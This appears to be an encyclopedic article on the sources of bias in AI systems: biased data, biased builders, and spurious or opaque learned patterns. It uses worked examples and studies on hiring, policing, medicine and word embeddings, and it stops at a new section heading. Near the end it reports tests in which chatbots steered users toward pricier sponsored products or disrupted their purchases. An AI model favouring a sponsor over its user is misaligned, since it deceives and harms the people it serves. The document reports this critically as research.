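# Why AI systems turn out flawed: biased data, biased builders, and spurious or inscrutable learned patterns

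## What the three explanations say

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sort job applications, estimate patients' risk of illness, pick out welfare claims for investigation and answer questions in ordinary language. Nearly all of them use machine learning, in which engineers collect many examples and run a program that finds patterns in them, instead of writing rules by hand. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes the facts of a new case and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Critics give three explanations for why some of these systems disadvantage certain people unfairly and some fail in ways their makers did not foresee.

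According to the data explanation, a model discriminates because it learns patterns from records of a world that discriminates, and discrimination is one of those patterns. The remedy, on this view, is better data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, put this view bluntly in 2020, after a sharpening tool had turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." LeCun added, as Stinson (2025) recounts in *Fuck the Algorithm*, that the same system would make everyone look African if its training pictures came from Senegal.

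According to the builder explanation, the slant comes from the people whose decisions shape the system, including engineers, managers, the company and the client who ordered it. They may build in an interest or a prejudice on purpose, or fail to notice whom a design leaves out. The remedy is to change the builders or bind the existing ones with rules. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) lists early measures of this kind, drawn up at a workshop for software designers. They include development teams with diverse backgrounds, early public discussion of designs, and a running record of biases like the one programmers keep of bugs.

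According to the pattern explanation, a model relies on a correlation that happens to hold in its training examples but has no bearing on the task, and nobody notices because nobody can read the model. This can happen even if the world is just and the builders are unprejudiced. The remedy, on this view, is a model that people can check.

A critic can accept all three explanations at once. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026), for instance, lists biased data and biased design as sources of harm, and opacity as a reason the harm persists.

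### How builders make a predictive model

Each explanation places the fault at a different stage in building a system. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) traces the development of a hypothetical loan-approval model. The builders first choose a population, such as past loan applicants in one state, and gather records on a sample of it. Each person's record is one example, made up of features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.

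The choice of label affects what the model learns. A model trained on whether people repaid earlier loans estimates something about borrowers, while one trained on whether people received loans imitates loan officers. Nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so the builders have to use a label like one of these as a proxy, a measurable thing that stands in for it.

Out of 1,000 examples, the team might use 600 for training and 100 for comparing versions of the model, and hold back 300 for a final test. Training needs a loss function, a formula that puts a number on each error. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is cross-entropy. Let *p* be the probability of repayment that the model gives for a borrower, and let *y* be 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The loss for that borrower is

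−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

For someone who repaid, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3 (with natural logarithms). The training program gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the average loss over the 600 examples. The formula doesn't account for fairness or for why a feature is associated with repayment, so the model can use any feature that lowers the loss. Because the loss is an average, a group that makes up 5% of the examples has little weight in it. Abeba Birhane's entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, lists this among the ways training itself can disadvantage a minority.

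The builders then test the model on the 300 examples not used in training, and they must decide what to measure. Applicants worry about the model refusing people who would have repaid, while lenders worry about it approving people who will not. A single error rate for everyone can also hide a fairness gap, the difference in a model's error rate between two groups. The model outputs a score between 0 and 1, so someone has to set the threshold above which the bank approves a loan. Once the system is in use, applicants may differ from the people in the sample, a difference statisticians call distribution shift.

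Critics who blame the data look at who is included in the examples and what the labels record. Critics who blame the builders look at their decisions, from the choice of population and label to the choice of threshold. The pattern explanation concerns training, where the only criterion is whether the loss falls. It also concerns testing, because 300 examples from the same sample share its quirks and so cannot reveal them.

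These explanations overlap. A label, for example, is data, but somebody chose it. Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "data is biased" because it treats data as a finished object and leaves out the process that produced it. They imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The researcher adds records of more women, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women low also adds more data on women but sees no change, because the labels are ratings by people, and more ratings of the same kind repeat the same judgement. "Biased data" would describe both cases, and both models need better data, but the hiring model needs a different label.

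### How builders make a language model

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, begins without labels of this sort, because the text itself supplies them. In pre-training, the developers assemble a very large corpus of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is cross-entropy again, with tens of thousands of possible outcomes instead of two. The result is a base model, which continues a passage in the manner of its corpus. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, like those in an exam paper.

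Post-training turns this into something usable. Developers train the model further on sample answers that show the behaviour they want. They also pay raters to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Some scores come from automatic checks, such as whether code runs. Many developers also write a specification, a document describing how the model should behave. Finally, a company that puts the model into a product usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message.

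*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system as a series of layers, from the corpus and tuning, up through the system prompt and application, to the live conversation. Each layer inherits something from the one beneath it. The data explanation applies to the bottom layer and the builder explanation mostly to the layers above it, although developers also select and filter the corpus. Raters fit both explanations, because their ratings are data but the developers hired them and told them what to look for. Accidental patterns can enter at any stage where training pushes a score up or a loss down. For example, if raters tended to prefer longer answers, even a wrong answer would score higher for being long.

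### What counts as bias

Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace the word "bias" to the Old French *biais*, a slant, and to the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve. They credit Batya Friedman, who co-wrote the workshop report, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum with first explicitly addressing bias in computer systems, in the 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*. Friedman and Nissenbaum define a system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

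Friedman and Nissenbaum illustrate the definition's two conditions with an automated credit adviser. If it turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, it does so systematically, but it isn't biased, because a lender has good reason to avoid such customers. If it gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, it is biased, because a surname has no relevance to credit and the disadvantage falls on the same people every time. If a random glitch corrupts the record of one applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname, the refusal is unfair, but the adviser is unreliable rather than biased, because the glitch could have hit anybody and would not single out the same group again.

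Friedman and Nissenbaum's other example is the Patriot missile system, which American forces used to intercept Iraqi Scuds in the Gulf War of 1991. Its software used an internal clock to help locate a Scud, and the calculation became less accurate the longer the system ran without a restart. Friedman and Nissenbaum attribute the deaths of at least 28 Americans in an attack at Dhahran to this fault. The error was systematic and its result terrible, but they do not count it as bias because it did not treat one group unfairly in favour of another.

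The definition gives no test for what counts as "unreasonable or inappropriate". A bad payment record seems a proper reason to refuse credit. But if lenders charged one group higher interest for decades, members of that group will have worse records, and people will disagree about whether the credit adviser wrongs them. Much of the dispute over the data explanation is about cases like this.

Statisticians use the same word without any moral charge. An estimator, a procedure for estimating some quantity, has a statistical bias equal to its average estimate minus the true value:

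bias = E[estimate] − true value.

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is statistically biased, but it does nobody an injustice. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) defines bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and not by another. When the paper was written, women made up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population, but whether either is a moral bias depends on a judgement about what the distribution ought to be and on facts about how it came about.

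The two standards can even conflict. Danks and London imagine an algorithm for allocating health care in a population whose present state is unjust. Its builders might deliberately train it on data that match the distribution they want instead of the one that exists, accepting a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. So "the data are biased" can mean either that the data are inaccurate or that they accurately reflect an unjust world. More careful measurement fixes only the first problem.

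For language models, it is often unclear what standard bias should be measured against. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that a loan decision can be compared with a law or a benchmark, but a short story or a piece of advice usually has no correct version. They would drop the word "bias" for most uses of language models and ask instead what position a model speaks from. That seems too sweeping where a standard is easy to state, and they accept that bias can be measured in limited settings, such as which pronoun a model inserts in a template letter. Still, their concern about standards applies to much of the research. Of the 189 papers on bias in AI and language models that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 82% gave no working definition of the term.

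### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the system and usually predate it. Technical bias arises from the way designers resolve technical problems, such as turning a quality into a number or fitting a task to limited equipment. In the workshop report's example, the layout and long written directions of punch-card voting equipment led less educated voters to spoil their ballots more often. Emergent bias appears only in use, typically some time after the design is complete, because knowledge, values or the users have changed. For example, American educational software that rewards competition can disadvantage pupils from a culture that prizes cooperation.

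These categories divide the field differently from the three explanations. Preexisting bias includes both the prejudice of society at large, which the data explanation covers, and the personal prejudice of a client or designer, which the builder explanation covers. Friedman and Nissenbaum group the two because both existed before the software did. Someone deciding whether to clean a dataset or replace a manager needs to distinguish between them.

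Accidental patterns have no category of their own. One could call them technical, since they come from the training procedure, or emergent, since they often cause harm only when the system is used on new people.

Stinson finds the scheme too coarse even for simple cases. Street Bump was a smartphone app that registered jolts during car journeys and reported them to a central system that directed road repairs. Smartphones were more common in richer neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods stood to get the repairs. Stinson cannot say whether this bias is preexisting, because wealth was already unequal, technical, because the app needed a certain kind of phone, or emergent, because the designers misjudged who would use it.

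Stinson also objects to the current habit of sorting cases into biased data, biased people and biased algorithms, because it confuses who is responsible for a bias with where in the system the bias is. A dataset can be biased whether or not the people who gathered it were careless, and programmers with good intentions can produce a biased model. On this view, the data and builder explanations often address separate questions about the same system, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

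### Spurious patterns and unreadable ones

The pattern explanation makes two claims that need separate support. The first claim is that the learned pattern is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not for reasons relevant to the task. A spurious correlation that a model relies on in its predictions is called a shortcut. The second claim is that people cannot tell why the system gives the outputs it does, which is called opacity.

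Suppose borrowers who applied at one branch of a bank repaid unusually well because, for two years, a local employer guaranteed their loans. A model may learn to favour that branch. When the guarantee ends, applying there no longer predicts repayment, and the model's predictions go wrong. Any loan officer could spot the branch in a scorecard with five entries, but perhaps nobody would in a neural network with thousands of features. The correlation is equally spurious in both models, and a network nobody can read might still rely entirely on sound relationships.

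A shortcut becomes a bias when its errors fall mainly on some group, for example because that group seldom uses the favoured branch. Like the Patriot's clock, a shortcut that worsens predictions for every applicant alike is systematic and possibly dangerous, but not unfair to anyone in particular.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, draw a related distinction that critics of opaque systems often miss. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that no one can follow them. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold. They borrow an example from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise based on what fruit people eat for breakfast, a rule that anyone could understand but no one could explain.

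A nonintuitive pattern may still be genuine. Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable where it finds true relationships that people would not have guessed, and in those cases how odd a rule looks is a poor guide to whether it is spurious. A simpler model, or a tool that describes a complex one, addresses inscrutability but does not establish that the rule is sound. To judge soundness, Selbst and Barocas would look outside the model, at records of how its builders made it, which alternatives they rejected and why. A more direct check would be to test the rule on fresh data from another place or time, where an accidental correlation is unlikely to hold.

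## The case that models learn bias from a discriminatory world

A model that fits its examples well will reproduce any injustice they record. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson wrote in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that in a racially stratified world, "any method of prediction will project the inequalities of ..."

*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, contains the mathematics behind this claim. Let *X* stand for a person's features and *Y* for the label. Of all possible scores, the one with the lowest average squared error is

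*r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

the proportion of people with features *x* whose label is 1. The same score minimises cross-entropy. If the label records whether a manager hired someone, then the best possible score is the rate at which managers hired people like that. A more powerful model only brings the score closer to that rate, so technical progress alone won't remove the bias.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) presents the best-known legal version of the argument. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) gave a shorter version to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law against job discrimination. Barocas and Selbst did not oppose the technology, and they expected some employers to adopt models because formal procedures leave less room for an individual manager's prejudice. But they worried that discrimination could get into a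 model by several routes without anyone intending it.

### Past decisions as labels

A model is trained as if its examples were correct. Barocas and Selbst imagine an employer that has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model that learns from those decisions will reject them too. Likewise, if supervisors rate disabled employees below colleagues who work equally well, a model trained on those ratings will do the same.

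Suppose an employer had 1,000 qualified applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B, and its managers hired 80% of the applicants from A and 40% from B. A model trained on these decisions and given each applicant's group will score A's applicants 0.80 and B's applicants 0.40. Those scores are optimal by the formula above, although all 1,000 people could do the job.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

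The obvious remedy is to remove the group from the records. But suppose the records also list membership of a club, to which 90% of A and 10% of B belong. The managers never cared about the club itself. Without the group, the model can only learn how often they hired members and non-members:

| | From A | From B | Hired | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 450 | 50 | 360 + 20 = 380 | 380 / 500 = 0.76 |
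| Non-members | 50 | 450 | 40 + 180 = 220 | 220 / 500 = 0.44 |

The average score is now 0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.728 for A, and 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.472 for B. The gap has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.256, or 64% of its original size.

That 64% is the square of 0.8, the difference between the two groups' membership rates. Because the club is an imperfect sign of the group, members outscore non-members by 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 instead of the full 0.40. Because each group has both members and non-members, the group averages differ by only 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256, which is 64% of 0.40. If the records list a second club with the same 90–10 split, and people in each group join it regardless of whether they belong to the first, 78% of the gap remains.

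Real records contain many weak proxies. *Classification* gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A single visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify it fairly accurately. With enough features, a model that isn't given the protected attribute can compute nearly the same function as one that is.

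The way the employer uses the scores can make the gap wider than it was under the managers. If everyone with a score above 0.5 gets an interview, 90% of A and 10% of B get one, a gap of 80 percentage points compared with the managers' 40. Models can also exaggerate a pattern during training. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites a study in which image-labelling models showed more gender bias than the datasets they had learned from.

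In the invented example, the employer could delete the club too. That is harder when a proxy is relevant to the job. Men and women may differ in years of programming experience because boys more often start young, but experience does matter for a programming job.

Amazon ran into the problem of proxies when it tried to automate the rating of job applicants. Reuters reported in 2018 that a team at the company had begun building programs in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars. The programs learned from résumés submitted to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the ratings for technical jobs favoured men. The programs marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure that the programs would not use other proxies, and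 Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters did not describe the training labels in detail, so the bias may have come from past hiring decisions, the shortage of women among the examples, or both.

Amazon's team could at least find the problem by examining the ratings. Kim and Eisler (2026) build an argument on this kind of testing in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*. An investigator can rerun an algorithm with the applicant's race changed, but can't do the same with a manager, who may judge two identical résumés differently depending on mood or the time of day.

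Kim and Eisler's argument concerns American law on disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. Plaintiffs in employment cases must identify a particular practice that causes the disparity. In 2011 the Supreme Court blocked a class action against Wal-Mart because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. But in 2025 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a nationwide action against Workday, which sells hiring software, and described the company's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler conclude that algorithms may make discrimination easier to prove, although they admit that plaintiffs seldom have the data they need. The government might not bring such cases for now, since the Trump administration indicated in June 2026 that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact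 claims.

Testing the model's accuracy will not reveal the problem, so an investigator has to compare the groups' results. Barocas and Selbst point out that an employer with biased data has no unbiased data to check the model against. In the example, the managers hired 76% of club members and the model gives club members a score of 0.76, so it will look accurate when tested on new records from the same managers.

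### Groups missing from the sample

A model can also fail a group because its training data includes too few of the group's members. This matters most when the outcome is predicted by different traits in that group than in the majority. A model that detects fake accounts, for example, may learn that unusual names are suspicious. In a community where most people have unique names, a common name would be the suspicious one, but a model with few examples from that community will apply the majority's rule. Barocas and Selbst make the same point about older employees. If the few who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger people who do, the model is unlikely to learn to give weight to the older employees' credentials.

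Earlier discrimination can cause a shortage of data about a group, since an employer that rarely hired its members has few records of how they perform. Collecting data in the most convenient way can also cause a shortage. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, describe a university that measures students' needs with a survey handed out at the counselling service, which misses the students who never go there. They also mention face datasets built from pictures of celebrities. A model trained on these will probably do worse on people from groups with few celebrities.

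A recent medical study shows both the effect and how hard it is to measure. In *Reducing demographic bias in biomedical machine learning for cancer detection*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect cancer from fragments of DNA in the blood, using chemical marks on the DNA that differ between tumours and healthy tissue. They had 703 samples from people who were not African American, of whom 49.1% (about 345) had cancer, and 207 from African Americans, of whom 10.6% (about 22) did. They split the samples into thirds and tested on each third in turn, after training on the other two.

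They measured the chance that the model would give a randomly chosen cancer patient a higher score than a randomly chosen person without cancer. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The model got 0.949 for people who were not African American and 0.826 for African Americans. The confidence intervals, 0.933 to 0.964 and 0.724 to 0.929, nearly overlap.

Li and colleagues think the models partly mistook DNA patterns associated with race for signs of cancer, because nearly all the cancer patients in the training data came from one group. If so, healthy people in that group should get higher cancer scores than healthy African Americans. They did, but the difference was statistically clear in only one of the three rounds. A second set of samples from other sources again gave a lower figure for African Americans (0.749 against 0.855), but it included only about three African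 Americans with cancer, and the interval ran from 0.27 to 1, so it adds almost no evidence. A shortage of patients from a group makes it hard to train a model for them and to show when a model works poorly for them.

The same researchers also built a model to detect liver cancer in patients who already had liver disease, 57 of them Hispanic and 97 not. The model did almost equally well for both groups, scoring 0.962 and 0.960. Hispanic patients were a minority of the sample, but each group included about 21 cancer cases. A minority group therefore doesn't always get worse predictions. The difference between the two datasets suggests that a group's share of the sample matters less than whether the model has enough cases of the disease in each group, and whether belonging to a group is itself a sign of disease in the training data.

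A fair result in one place also doesn't guarantee a fair result elsewhere. In the opinion article *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a test of skin-disease models at a clinic in Colombia that treats patients remotely. The differences in performance between groups were fairly small where the developers built the models but substantially larger in Colombia. Equipment, referral habits and the frequency of diseases all vary between places, so they argue that adding more kinds of people to a dataset is not enough. They want developers to test models locally and to keep checking them in use.

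### Outcomes measured less accurately for some groups

A dataset can include everyone and still record some people's outcomes badly. Crime is the usual example. Nobody has a list of who committed offences, so builders use arrests as a proxy. Suppose two districts have 1,000 residents each, and 100 people in each commit an offence. The police patrol one district heavily and arrest 60 of the offenders there, but only 30 in the other. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will give residents of the first district an average risk of 0.06 and those of the second 0.03, although both districts have the same offence rate.

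Bias can arise this way even when the groups themselves do not differ, if people measure them differently. Fazelpour and Danks call this label bias and point out that it can create new inequalities as well as preserve old ones. If teachers rate two equally good students differently and a university awards scholarships based on predicted ratings, the students will have unequal prospects. Similarly, health care spending understates illness among people who get less care. A widely used American algorithm that relied on spending underestimated the needs of Black patients.

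Sometimes the data lack outcomes for people whom a past decision excluded. A university knows the grades of the students it admitted but can't know how the applicants it rejected would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the admissions office wrongly turned away most applicants from one school, its records contain little evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Feedback from the model's own decisions

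When people act on a model's predictions, their actions affect the data collected next. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have recorded 30 crimes in one and 10 in the other. Each day a program sends officers to one district, chosen at random in proportion to the recorded crimes, and officers only record crimes where they go. Initially, they will go to the first district about three days out of four, so about three quarters of the newly recorded crimes will come from there. On average, that district's share of recorded crime stays at three quarters however long the program runs. If the program instead always picks the district with more recorded crime, the police will never record another crime in the second district.

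Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed a similar process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They showed that if one of two districts has even slightly more crime than the other, the program will eventually send nearly all patrols there.

The year before, Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To Predict and Serve?* had applied a real crime-forecasting algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm was the published method of PredPol, a company that sold forecasts to police forces. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups used drugs at roughly equal rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated the effect of adding newly discovered crimes to the records, policing became more concentrated in the targeted areas. This was a simulation, so it does not show how Oakland was actually policed.

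Language models can enter this kind of loop when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way gradually lost the rare parts of the original distribution. They infer that groups with little text of their own are the most likely to disappear from the models' output. That seems plausible, but it is an extrapolation from a general finding about rare content.

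### What models learn from ordinary text

Hiring models learn from decisions about people, but language models learn mostly from text that wasn't written to make such decisions, so it is less obvious that they would pick up discrimination. The classic evidence that they do comes from word embeddings, an earlier technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* repeats a well-known example in which an embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

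In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published a systematic test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. People are faster when a pair, such as flowers and pleasant words, feels natural to them. For embeddings, Caliskan and her co-authors replaced reaction time with the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is close to 1 when they point the same way. The association of a word *w* with pleasantness is

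*s*(*w*) = average cos(*w*, pleasant words) − average cos(*w*, unpleasant words).

To compare two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, they divided the difference between the sets' average values of *s* by the standard deviation of *s* across both sets.

They applied the test to an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insects were, by 1.50 standard deviations, and European American names more strongly than African American names, by 1.41. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) confirmed the result for names with a larger set of emotional words but found no clear difference in how positive the associations of men's and women's names were. So text does not associate every disadvantaged group with worse emotions, and some stereotypes concern roles instead.

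*Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) describes another test, in which Caliskan and her co-authors compared the embedding with official American employment statistics. Across 50 occupations, how strongly the embedding associated an occupation with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women. This association is a fairly accurate picture of the labour market, whereas the association of names with unpleasantness is a prejudice, but the embedding contains both in the same form. Caliskan and her co-authors accordingly describe text as containing "accurate imprints of our historic biases".

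The effects showed up in products. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". When Caliskan and her co-authors put Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse into Google Translate, the English translation used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse.

Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues tested for bias in models' decisions, rather than in their embeddings, in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent sex and race at random, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from the models. The models gave Black men lower scores than white men with similar qualifications, but gave women higher scores than similar men. An and colleagues estimated that these differences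 could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

The result for Black men fits the data explanation. The result for women is harder to explain as bias copied from the past, and Amazon's programs had erred in the opposite direction, against women. Perhaps recent text favours women in this setting, or perhaps developers pushed the models that way in post-training. Testing only finished models can't show which is right, so other researchers compare models at successive stages of training.

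### An accurate record of an unequal world

Most of the faults described so far were in the data, which contained prejudiced decisions, left people out or measured them badly. The occupation statistics raise a harder problem because they are correct. The payment records of borrowers whom lenders overcharged for decades may also be correct. If those borrowers really are less likely to repay, a model that gives them lower scores is making no error, and its statistical bias may be zero. Critics of the data explanation can reasonably ask what is wrong with such a model.

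Barocas and Selbst divide discriminatory models into those that are "not good enough", because of faulty data, and those that are "too good", because they accurately pick up an unequal distribution of something the employer legitimately wants. In their example, the company Evolv found that one of the best predictors of how soon employees would quit was how far they lived from work. In segregated American cities, that distance can also be closely related to race. Evolv stopped using distance, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how relevant a feature must be to justify its use, or how closely related to race it must be to rule it out. They also warn that disparate-impact law handles such cases badly, because an employer can defend a model by showing that it predicts job performance.

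Less accurate predictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. If a health service ignored a higher rate of diabetes in a poor district because the difference had unjust causes, it would send too few nurses there.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman gives the most developed reply in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. Hellman accepts that accurate data can reflect injustice, and locates the wrong in how decision-makers use the data. Someone who treats the effects of a past injustice as a reason to disadvantage its victims again compounds that injustice, and this counts as a reason against the decision. One of Hellman's examples is an insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more because they are more likely to be hurt. The insurer did not cause the violence, and its statistics may be sound, but it adds a financial burden to the harm the victims have already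 suffered.

Hellman's principle gives a reason to avoid compounding injustice, but other reasons can outweigh it. A lender that ignored every unpaid debt with an unjust cause might go bankrupt. Applying the principle also requires knowing history that the data do not contain. A 70% repayment rate looks the same whether it comes from decades of overcharging or from something nobody is to blame for, and people who disagree about the causes will disagree about whether the lender is compounding an injustice.

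The view that models learn bias from a discriminatory world explains why the same accurate prediction can be objectionable in one use and welcome in another. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university where racism makes minority students less likely to succeed. A model trained on its records will correctly predict lower success for such students. Using the prediction to refuse them places harms them a second time, while using it to offer them tutoring starts to repair the harm.

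Barocas and Selbst trace the disagreement to two theories of what discrimination law is for. Under the anticlassification theory, the law should stop decision-makers from treating people differently because of a protected attribute, so a lender that relies on accurate payment records and never considers race has a strong defence. Under the antisubordination theory, the law should prevent practices that keep disadvantaged groups in an inferior position, so the lender's accuracy is not a sufficient defence.

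If women leave a company early because it is hostile to them, its records of who stayed may be accurate, and a model trained on them will correctly predict that the next women will leave early too. Barocas and Selbst note that such a model treats working conditions as fixed, although the employer could change them with better training, family-friendly hours or a more welcoming culture. The old records would then no longer predict who stays.

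## The case that builders put the bias in

A company that trains a model on its staff records to predict who will leave could have asked why people leave instead. Critics who blame the builders start from choices like this, but they make different accusations. Some think builders are prejudiced, and others think builders overlook people unlike themselves. Still others blame institutions for choosing goals and measures that disadvantage certain groups, or accuse companies of slanting their systems on purpose.

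Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. A company whose engineers are nearly all men may have no prejudiced engineers, and a company that steers customers towards its own products could have a very diverse staff.

### Prejudice, blind spots and institutional goals

Barocas and Selbst described how a prejudiced employer could use machine learning to hide intentional discrimination, which they called masking. The employer could train a model on examples in which the disliked group does badly, or leave out the features that would identify the group's most capable members, and then present the model as neutral. The model might look exactly like one that a careless employer had built in good faith. Still, they expected unintentional discrimination to be far more common, and an employer who wants to discriminate usually has simpler ways to do it.

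One person's prejudice is also unlikely to affect a hiring model that several departments have to approve, because it would have to get past many colleagues. It can more easily affect a chatbot, where anyone with access to the system prompt can change millions of answers by adding a sentence.

According to the argument about blind spots, builders with no ill will can still miss flaws that people from other groups would notice. *Discriminating Systems* (Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, 2019) reported that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Suppose only members of one group would notice a flaw, and that group makes up 10% of the public but only 2% of the profession. A team of ten picked at random from the public would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including nobody from the group, and a team of ten picked at random from the profession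 would have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰).

Apple's Health app is a plausible example, although it wasn't an AI system. When Apple released it in 2014, users could record their sodium intake but not their menstrual periods. No dataset caused that omission, and Apple added period tracking the following year. But the calculation above assumes that outsiders never notice the flaw, which is too strong. A team that measures error rates separately for each group can find a fairness gap whoever its members are. Workforce figures therefore show that blind spots are likely, but not that they caused a particular failure. Bo Cowgill and colleagues tested the link more directly in an experiment with programmers.

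The evidence that institutional goals matter is stronger, because researchers can change the goal while keeping the records the same. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), by Hadi Elzayn, Evelyn Smith and colleagues, estimated that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency did not consider race when choosing whom to audit. Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. Using the same records, the researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit among those claimants. Choosing the people who had underreported the most tax did not lead to more audits of Black claimants, but looking for wrongly claimed credits or trying to avoid audits that find nothing tended to.

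Suppose one tax return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error, and another has a 30% chance of containing a $5,000 error. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits will pick the first return. An agency that wants to recover the most money will pick the second, because its expected error is $1,500, compared with $450 for the first. If one group files more returns of the first kind, the agency's choice of goal affects how often it audits that group. This can happen even if nobody at the agency is prejudiced or ignorant, and better data would not change the result.

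### Deliberate slant in airline bookings

The classic case of deliberate bias predates most machine learning. In the 1980s, American travel agents looked up flights in computer reservation systems. American Airlines owned Sabre and United Airlines owned Apollo, the two systems that dominated the market. Friedman and Nissenbaum explained in a 1996 article that both systems favored trips on which a single carrier flew every leg.

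Suppose a traveller from Phoenix to London has to change planes in New York. A trip with American on both legs would rank above an equally fast trip that switched to British Airways, although the traveller changes planes either way. The rule disadvantaged foreign airlines with few flights inside the United States, and domestic airlines that did not fly abroad. Each screen showed only a few flights, and agents made 90% of their bookings from the first screen, so an airline could lose a lot of business from even a small drop in rank.

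Programmers wrote the rule behind this ranking by hand, so neither discriminatory records nor accidental patterns can explain it. The rule alone does not prove a bad motive, because passengers might reasonably prefer to stay with one airline, which will rebook them if the first flight is late. The clearest evidence of intent came from Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, who told Congress that the preferential display of its flights was the competitive reason for creating Sabre.

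Chatbots that carry advertising could repeat the practice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how language models handle conflicts between a user's interests and a company's. Most models favored the company in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 disrupted a purchase by bringing up sponsored options in 94%. These were test scenarios, so they don't show that either developer has sold its recommendations.

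### Whether language models share their makers' politics

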